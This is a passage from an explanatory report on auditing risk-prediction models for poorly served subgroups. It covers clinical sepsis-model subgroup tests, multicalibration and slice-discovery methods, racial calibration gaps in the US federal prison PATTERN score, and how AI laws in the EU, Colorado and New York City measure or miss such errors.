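| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
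| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

The thirteen groups overlap heavily. Eight involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and 1,095 of the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure appear again under "acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis". The published list also includes "nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia" twice, once with 310 patients and once with 1,468, so at least one of the labels must be a mistake.

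The subgroup of patients with nonspecific lung disease and no infection probably should not have passed the significance test. Its 95% interval includes the minimum of 0.944, yet the reported p-values are all below 0.0001. The test was based on 100 random resamples of the patients. If the researchers treated these as independent measurements, almost any difference would have looked significant. This hardly matters for the subgroups with AUROCs below 0.9, which are far enough below the minimum.

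### Low AUROC with accurate scores

A group can have a low AUROC even if every score is right. In an earlier example, a calibrated model scored 50 older people at 0.1 and 50 younger people at 0.5, exactly matching the frequency in each group. Across all 100 people, the AUROC is 0.74. Within each age group it is 0.5, no better than guessing, because everyone in the group has the same score. Judged by AUROC, both groups would look badly served.

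Patients with sepsis and anaemia are all seriously ill, so evaluating the model only on them leaves out the easy comparisons between a septic patient and someone with a minor complaint. Part of the drop from 0.986 to 0.85 would therefore probably occur even if the model's scores were perfect.

AUROC can also miss a fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved the predicted risk of every patient with sepsis, the AUROC among those patients would stay the same. An auditor has to compare predicted with observed rates to find that fault, as in the test on everyone who fits a profile.

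### Why thousands of tests produce false alarms

Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with Slice Finder, an older program that tests every group definable by one or two features. Their data contained 34,716 such groups. If the model served all of them equally well and an auditor flagged every group with a p-value below 0.05, an average of 5% of the groups, or about 1,736, would be flagged by chance.

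The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Each group would then need a p-value below about 0.0000014, and the chance of even one false alarm would be at most 5%. AFISP uses a slightly less strict version called Holm–Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with that same threshold, then goes through the rest in increasing order, dividing 0.05 by one less each time, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With either method, a small group with a real problem may have too few patients to be flagged.

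AFISP needs a milder correction because it tests only the rules that SIRUS generates. But SIRUS generates those rules from the same patients used to test them, so counting only those rules understates the extent of the search. Testing them on new patients would be safer.

Slice Finder flagged 748 groups, which included all 13 of AFISP's. Few of the 748 are likely to be chance findings, because the researchers required each group to have at least 400 patients and an effect size of at least 0.4. In a group of 400, chance typically moves the average loss by about 1/√400 = 0.05 standard deviations, an eighth of the required difference. Most of the 748 described much the same patients as one of AFISP's groups, but a doctor would still have had to read them all. AFISP's list is shorter, but AFISP may miss more problem groups. In 50 simulated datasets with one planted problem group each, Slice Finder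 found the group 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, although the difference could still be chance.

### Bias scan, multicalibration and trees

The bias scan that Zhang and Neill used on the COMPAS scores handles the number of groups differently. It looks for a group in which the observed odds of the outcome differ from the predicted odds by some constant factor q. If person i in the group has score pᵢ and label yᵢ, the strength of the evidence is

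max over q of [ln q · Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q · pᵢ)]

This measures how much better the predictions fit the labels after multiplying their odds by q. If 100 people each have a score of 0.3 and 50 of them have the outcome, the best q is 2.33 and the evidence is 8.7. If 35 of them have it, the evidence is 0.6.

A group may combine any values of any features, so four features with five values each define nearly a million groups. The scan takes one feature at a time and orders its values so that only a few combinations need checking. It cycles through the features until the evidence stops increasing. This is fast, but it can miss the strongest group.

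To find out how strong the evidence for a group could be by chance, Zhang and Neill draw artificial outcomes from the model's own scores, so that the model is correct by construction. They run the whole search on these outcomes, record the evidence for the strongest group, and repeat. A group in the real data counts only if its evidence is stronger than nearly all of these recorded values. This comparison accounts for every group the search could have picked.

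*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem of judging a model by groups picked out after the outcomes are known. If such a group did better than its scores implied, the learning algorithm may have modelled its members poorly, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore holds a model responsible for every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand, and for no others. A predictor is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, among the members of each group who receive a score v, the average true risk is within α of v.

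Their example is a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. If it then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, the forecasts could hardly be better, although four of the twenty would be uncovered at λ = 0.4.

An algorithm can make a model multicalibrated by finding a group and a range of scores where the average outcome differs from the average score by more than α, shifting those scores, and repeating until it finds no more. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, with groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender. Their models predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. The average calibration error across groups fell from 0.083 to 0.065 at one hospital and from 0.111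 to 0.080 at the other. AUROC changed by at most 0.01, so an auditor who looked only at AUROC would have missed both the calibration error and its reduction.

The correction ignored groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample. At the children's hospital, American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 28 of the 22,222 visits, or 0.13%. Once the researchers divided them by gender, at least one of the two groups was too small to be corrected.

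Developers do not always need a special correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that some uncorrected models already had low errors across groups, though correction generally lowered them further. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration of a whole model has given better results across groups than setting data aside for a multicalibration step.

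Decision trees offer a third way to search. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, divide people in two again and again. At each step, their algorithm tries every feature and cut-off and picks the split with the largest value of

(difference in performance ÷ standard error of the difference)²

It then removes branches that add little. The researchers also advise splitting the sample, as described earlier, to get an unbiased estimate of each group's performance.

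One test of this search used a model that predicts six-year lung cancer risk and data from 48,909 people in a screening trial. In 70% of 1,000 runs, the tree made no split. The model's AUROC across all participants was only 0.68, so a model can be mediocre without having an obvious group of badly served patients. The search can also miss groups that exist. In a simulation with 1,000 people and four true groups, the AUROC version of the algorithm recovered exactly those groups in about 3% of runs and usually made too few splits.

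### Whether people can use the results

AFISP can describe its groups in words because medical records list patients' illnesses. Images come with no such list, so slice discovery programs group images, or texts, that a neural network represents in similar ways. *The Spotlight*, by d'Eon and colleagues (2022), searches a network's internal representations for a region where the average loss is high. It picked out Spanish passages in an otherwise English dataset. Someone then has to look at each group, or slice, and say what its members have in common.

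Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model often got wrong. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object.

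Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for slices from a program called DOMINO, 49% for slices from another called PlaneSpot, and 35% when students saw a random sample of the model's failures instead. The random sample most resembles giving a policymaker the members of an uncovered group and asking what kind of person the models fail.

The students were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when its photographs clearly belonged together. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not there are trees in front of them. A program that looks for errors can still collect twenty missed giraffes behind trees, and people who see them will wrongly blame the trees. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two programs.

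Rules on recorded features remove some of this guesswork. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists use an interactive search tool on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. One task was to find where a model mispredicted satisfaction, which it did for 4.8% of passengers. Eight of the 13 noticed that it often failed for people outside the airline's loyalty programme. The tool shows the model's error rate for everyone who matches a rule, so users could check an idea at once by editing the rule. Five still wondered whether the features that defined their groups had appeared by chance. The tool searches one part of the data and evaluates groups on another, but users could not settle that question with it.

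*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searches for groups of medical images on which a model that detects enlarged hearts does badly. It then describes those groups using patients' recorded details, so it relies less on a viewer's impression. As a check, the researchers also add artificial marks to some images to create groups where they know how the model performs.

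### Patients on whom two models disagree

All these searches need known outcomes, but a doctor wants a warning before a patient's outcome is known. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) tried to provide such a warning for the GRACE score, a widely used estimate of the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or a similar emergency.

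Their method compares the score with a second estimate that needs only summary statistics from the original patients: the averages and covariances of the features among those who died and among those who survived. If ŷ is the risk according to GRACE, and P is the risk that these statistics imply for someone with that score, the unreliability is

U = |P − ŷ|

The researchers tested this on 29,286 patients, of whom 7% died. Among the 1% with the highest unreliability, more patients died than GRACE predicted, and the score was worse at ranking them. But P and ŷ depend on a patient only through the GRACE score, so patients with the same score always get the same warning. In this form, the method can only identify ranges of the score that need correcting.

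Myers and colleagues point out that a prediction with a low U can still be wrong. If the recorded features do not distinguish patients who will die from those who will survive, the two estimates can agree and both be useless. For example, all three models agreed on Person E in the first section's table, and all three were wrong.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for whole groups of patients on whom two models disagree. Among the groups large enough to test properly, the evidence of disagreement was strongest for patients with a cardiac diagnosis. The paper presents this as a reason to investigate further, since disagreement alone does not establish that either model is biased or unsafe.

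### Direct search and the uncovered group compared

| | Direct search | Uncovered group |
|---|---|---|
| Model judged | The one the hospital uses | Every model in the ensemble |
| Patients examined | Everyone in a group, including those the model got right | Only those whose outcome no model came close to |
| Effect of chance | Averages out in large groups, but many groups need a correction | Can put any one patient in or out of the group |
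| Result | Rules that apply to new patients | A list of past patients that still needs a profile |
| Fault linked to something unrecorded | Usually missed | Patients may be on the list, but a profile cannot say why |
| Whether another model would do better | Unknown without a further test | Partly visible |

For a hospital with one model, direct search is the better place to start. It examines the predictions that doctors see, and it is less likely to mistake chance errors for a badly served group. Its weakness is that it cannot show whether the model is faulty or the patients are hard to predict. In one simulation, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson tested their algorithms on a model with the right formula and data in which one group's outcomes varied more. The algorithms correctly identified that group in 86% to 96% of runs, although no better model was possible.

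The auditor can then compare the hospital's model with several others built in different ways. If the others do no better for the group on new patients, the data probably limit accuracy. If one does clearly better, the hospital's model has a fixable fault. The auditor has to compare each model's average error across the whole group, because picking the model with the closest prediction for each patient would bring back the problem of choosing by outcome.

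An auditor can also search directly for groups of patients that each of several models predicts badly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) did this for models that predict risk in heart patients. Many of the models performed differently across groups defined by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure, and most of these patterns also appeared in separate data.

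Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained their model with more patients from its worst subgroup, those with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, to test whether the fault could be fixed. Adding 2,000 such patients from the network's other hospitals raised the subgroup's AUROC to about the level of many of the other subgroups on the list, and also improved the AUROC for all patients. The researchers call the gap largely fixable, though every subgroup on that list was still below their minimum of 0.944.

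If an auditor had trained an ensemble of 61 models on the first hospital's patients, the training data would have included too few people with both conditions, and the models would probably all have predicted badly for the same patients. The auditor might then have wrongly concluded that these patients were unpredictable, when adding records from the other hospitals would have been enough to predict them.

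## Oversight of deployed tools: the US federal prison risk score and AI law

The hospital researchers could retrain the model they were checking because they had built it. Regulators and legislators usually oversee systems that other people built, and have to decide where to look first. Moondra and colleagues tentatively suggest that they could use uncovered groups to find where models systematically under-perform. The researchers also hold that everyone should have an upper limit on the error in the prediction made about them, and call this essential for judging whether a deployed tool complies with rules on risk.

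Researchers can test both ideas with PATTERN, the score that US federal prisons use to estimate who will re-offend. Federal law requires a yearly review of the score, and the reviewers publish detailed counts.

### What PATTERN decides

The First Step Act, a 2018 law meant to reduce re-offending, required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess everyone in its custody. The assessment tool, PATTERN, came into use in January 2020. Staff add up points for as many as 14 items, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and programmes completed. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for any re-offending and one for violent re-offending. The total places a person at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

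The risk level affects when people leave prison. People whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and the credit counts towards early supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales earn five more days. People at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have any credit applied, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

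A few points can decide a prisoner's risk level. On the men's general scale, a 24-year-old gets 35 points for his age and 8 for a short criminal history, and loses 2 for a high-school diploma. If nothing else changes his score, his total is 41, and medium risk starts at 40. Completing one programme would take off 3 points and make him low risk. But when GAO reviewed the files of 16 prisoners, 10 had been on a waiting list for at least one programme for more than two years.

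### What the latest review found

The latest published review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024), which GAO still described as the most recent one 17 months after it appeared. It covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. They left before the prisons began using PATTERN, so the reviewers calculated their scores from old records.

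The reviewers counted people as re-offenders if, within three years, police arrested them again or they returned to federal prison. Arrests for traffic offences other than drink-driving did not count. By that measure, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women re-offended. The general scale's AUROC was about 0.78 for both sexes.

To test for racial bias, the reviewers compared people of different racial and ethnic groups who had the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to re-offend than white men with the same general score, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Relative to white men, PATTERN therefore overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian men and underpredicted it for Native American men. Among women, it overpredicted risk by 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 points for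 Hispanic women, and underpredicted it by 11.1 points for Native American women.

Unlike the general scale, the violent scale underestimates Black men's risk relative to white men's. Black men are 4.9 points more likely to re-offend violently than white men with the same score. Lowering Black men's scores on both scales would therefore correct the error on the general scale but enlarge the one on the violent scale.

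This method only compares each group with white people, so it cannot show whether the scores are too high or too low for everyone. PATTERN's points are not probabilities, and the review does not convert them. It does publish the number of re-offenders at each risk level, which gives these rates for the general scale:

| Group | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 11.8% | 32.3% | 63.1% | 80.4% |
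| Black men | 6.7% | 29.7% | 55.3% | 75.6% |
| Hispanic men | 6.7% | 30.8% | 58.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian men | 2.7% | 19.6% | 53.3% | 80.3% |
| Native American men | 11.8% | 56.0% | 77.9% | 87.4% |
| All men | 9.6% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| All women | 7.4% | 33.7% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Native American men rated low risk re-offended about as often as Black men rated medium risk, but only the men rated low risk could earn the extra credit.

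Except at high risk, each level corresponds to roughly the same chance of re-offending for men and women. But 64% of the women who re-offended had been at minimum or low risk, compared with 30% of the men, mostly because 81% of all women and only 52% of all men were at those levels. An audit that counted missed re-offenders would make the women's scale look much worse than the men's.

The National Institute of Justice calls the racial differences its leading concern about PATTERN. In 2022 the Justice Department changed the cut-offs between risk levels, which narrowed the gap between races in how many people are placed at the higher levels. The change did not correct the scores themselves, and the overprediction for Black men and women has since grown.

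### The men at low risk who re-offended

An auditor can treat each risk level's overall re-offending rate as the predicted probability and work out who would be uncovered. At a margin of 0.4, men at minimum or low risk are uncovered if they re-offended, and men at high risk if they did not. All 8,582 men at medium risk are uncovered whether or not they re-offended, because their rate of 0.589 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In total, 15,409 of the 35,136 men, or 44%, are uncovered. At a margin of 0.45, the share falls to 29%.

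The auditor took these probabilities from the outcomes of men as a whole, so they match those outcomes exactly. If a regulator required an error of at most 0.4 for every person, PATTERN would therefore fail that requirement for 44% of men, even if its scores were right for every group. When outcomes are this uncertain, a tool cannot meet the upper limit that Moondra and colleagues want.

The list of uncovered men is also misleading. Of the 4,617 men who re-offended after being rated low risk, 1,623 were Black and 257 were Native American. A policymaker who profiled the list would notice Black men first because they are the largest group. But if everyone rated low risk had re-offended at the average rate, the list would have included about 1,716 Black men and 144 Native American men. The actual list has about 93 fewer Black men and 113 more Native American men than that.

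PATTERN's reviewers found this blind spot without an ensemble, by comparing rates for groups they had chosen in advance.

### What an audit with many models would add

The review doesn't explain why PATTERN underestimates Native American men's risk, but other models could help explain it. Of these men, 82% had a drug problem on file and had completed no treatment, compared with 53% of white men. The men's general scale already includes this item but may give it too little weight. The best and worst answers differ by only 6 points, while age alone can add 35.

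An auditor could train a few dozen models of similar accuracy on people released in earlier years, using the same items and leaving out race, and then score the 2019 releases. If some of these models predict a risk near 56% for the Native American men PATTERN rates as low risk, without becoming less accurate for others, the problem is PATTERN's weights. If none does, the items probably lack the information. The auditor should also check the label, because a return to federal prison can follow a breach of release conditions without any new crime. Counting returns and arrests separately would help.

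The audit could also look at people whom no law singles out. The review has no table of errors by age or length of criminal record, so it can't show whether PATTERN misjudges young people with few prior offences, the profile of the uncovered COMPAS defendants. The low risk level may understate the risk of young men with short records even if their scores are right. It runs from 6 to 39 points on the men's general scale, and each point goes with about 5% higher odds of re-offending, so a man at the top has roughly five times the odds of a man at the bottom. Men under 26 start with 35 points, so those with short records will often be near the top.

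An auditor needs one record per person, with the items, the score and any arrests in the three years after release. The score should be the one staff gave, because the reviewers treated people waiting for a high-school equivalency course as not enrolled, while the Bureau counts them as participants. This changes the score on the general scales by 1 point for men and 3 for women. People released from January 2020 onwards are the first who could have been scored during their sentence.

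The reviewers, two outside consultants under contract to the National Institute of Justice, already have most of these data. GAO obtained individual records from the Bureau for its own audit, so it could probably run an independent check if it also got the arrest data. A university researcher would need the Bureau's agreement. The numbers are large enough for a search. With 1,000 people at a true risk of 0.3, sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Native American women had only 248 releases in the year, which is too few for a detailed search.

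### Responses and what they cost

When staff assess prisoners, nobody can tell which of them the models will all predict poorly, though an auditor can three years after their release. Of the 5,459 Black men rated low risk, 1,623 went on to re-offend, and they had the same rating as the 3,836 who did not. Officials can act only on a profile, so any action affects everyone who fits it.

Suppose 1,000 people fit a profile and have a true risk of 0.3. Of these, 300 will re-offend, so treating everyone as high risk wrongly burdens the other 700. Under PATTERN, each person treated this way loses at least five days' credit in every 30, or 60 days over 360 days of earning. For the 700, that adds up to 42,000 days, or about 115 years, of extra custody. The 300 are also released later, but they may still re-offend afterwards.

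This is worth doing only if a policymaker considers missing one re-offender at least 2.33 times as bad (700 divided by 300) as burdening one person wrongly. If the tool already put these people's risk at 0.3, its score was right, and the audit provides no new reason to change their treatment.

Other responses try to tell the 300 from the 700. The table compares them, using made-up but plausible figures for the last two rows:

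| Response | Re-offenders flagged, of 300 | Others burdened, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone at low risk | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone as high risk | 300 | 700 |
| Human reviewers who flag 60% of re-offenders and 20% of others | 180 | 140 |
| A new feature that splits the group into halves with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, with the second half flagged | 250 | 250 |

Human review works only if reviewers have information the model doesn't use. If they see only the same file, they might flag people almost at random, and a random third would include 100 re-offenders and 233 others. The petition to the warden is already a form of human review, but it is open only to people at medium or high risk, so it can correct only overpredictions. It also takes staff time, and staff missed the Bureau's 28-day limit on about a quarter of the initial risk assessments that GAO examined.

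Abstaining means giving no prediction for people who fit the profile. The First Step Act does not allow this, because it requires a risk level for every prisoner. Congress could allow it, but would then have to decide whether people without a level get the extra credit, and that decision would matter more than the abstention.

New features can reduce irreducible error if they are accurate (fourth row of the table). GAO found 97 programmes and activities that each had a single participant on record. Officials said these were probably codes left over from people's previous prisons, so a model trained on such data would learn from clerical errors. The Bureau is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a record of new convictions, which could replace arrests as the label. Using convictions might remove part of the racial difference if the police arrest some groups more readily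 than others. In August 2024 nobody knew when the data would be ready, and in January 2026 it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could use them.

PATTERN already uses a separate model for women. The women's general scale subtracts 6 points for a high-school diploma, while the men's subtracts 2. But a separate model is fitted to fewer people. Only 285 women in the sample re-offended violently, and the women's violent scale put 76% of them at minimum or low risk. A separate model for Native American men would also raise people's risk level because of their race, which would almost certainly bring a constitutional challenge. Reweighting the items for everyone avoids that problem.

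Withdrawing the tool would end its benefits as well as its errors. On the general scale, 16,866 men in the sample were rated medium or high risk, and 5,393 of them did not re-offend. If everyone earned credit at the higher rate, those 5,393 would no longer lose out, but the 11,473 who did re-offend would also gain. The real numbers would be smaller, because only 57% of the men had offences that allowed them to earn credit. If the Bureau went back to staff judgement instead, someone would need to measure the errors in those judgements too, and they may be worse.

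### What AI law requires in late 2026

PATTERN gets its yearly review from a law written for one tool. More general AI laws cover many tools but ask for less.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In the text adopted in 2024, Annex IV requires providers to document a system's accuracy for the specific people or groups they intend it to be used on. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and override it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life.

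The wording on "groups" goes beyond race and sex, so a provider could report accuracy for young people with short records. But nothing requires it to choose that group, and poor accuracy in a group nobody chose will stay hidden. Monitoring after sale is more promising because it can include real outcomes. However, the maker of a hiring tool seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done, and the 2024 text exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement users.

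These duties have not started for systems on the Annex III list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, accuracy and human oversight. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

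One amendment makes audits easier. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital could, under the same safeguards, check whether a model it bought makes more errors for some ethnic groups.

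Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the old law took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

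The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as education and employment. It replaces the state's earlier AI Act, dropping the duty of care and yearly assessments but keeping duties to disclose and to keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that after an adverse decision, people can correct their data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. These rights may help someone whom every model misjudges, but reviewers would see such people one at a time, and companies would not have to count them.

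New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The calculation doesn't consider who was suited to the job, so a tool could reject all the best applicants in every group and still get a ratio of 1 for each group.

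| Law | Status in December 2026 | What someone must measure | Could it reveal a blind spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Step Act | In force | Predictions against re-offending, with checks by race and ethnicity | Yes, in the listed groups |
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Accuracy for relevant groups, and performance after sale | Yes, if the provider picks the right group and learns the outcomes |
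| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed | No error rates; disclosure and records only | Not by itself |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | No, because it does not measure errors |

None of the four requires anyone to compare several models' errors on the same people, so none would produce an uncovered group directly.

### Monitoring across companies

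All four laws also apply to one system at a time, but a person's prospects can depend on several. Toups and colleagues point out that someone whom one system fails can often get a second medical opinion or switch banks, which does not help someone whom every system fails. Each company sees only its own column of the failure matrix, so it can't tell which of these situations a customer is in. A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can see part of the pattern but has little reason to publish it, so there is a case for having a regulator track failures across systems.

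If anyone can buy the products, a regulator could send each one the same test cases and count the cases that all of them get wrong. This requires no customer data or company permission, and researchers have already done it with commercial speech, face and text services. But the test cases may not resemble real customers. For example, recordings of volunteers reading digits in a quiet room would not represent a caller with a rare accent on a bad line.

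Hiring and lending systems are not on open sale, so a regulator would need legal power to obtain their decisions. Each company could submit its decisions under a shared code for each person, and the regulator could join them into a failure matrix. This raises a serious privacy objection, because a list of people whom every lender has refused would do great harm if it leaked or if lenders began to use it. The regulator could publish only totals and delete the codes afterwards, but the list would still have to exist during the count. In Europe, the 2024 text of the AI Act forbids companies that rely on its permission to process sensitive data from passing that data to anyone else, so a count by ethnicity would need a separate legal basis.

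Even if records were joined, they would show only refusals, and usually nobody knows which refusals were errors. Speech recognition and medical diagnosis are easier places to start, because predictions can be checked against a transcript or a biopsy.

The cost depends mainly on how rare the failures are. If every product fails the same 1% or so of people, a regulator needs roughly 9,500 labelled cases to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, and about as many more for each group it wants to report on separately. It also has to keep buying new cases, because companies will want to see the ones every product got wrong. Sharing those cases is the quickest way to get the failures fixed, but once developers have trained on them, a better score on them no longer shows that the products work for anyone else.
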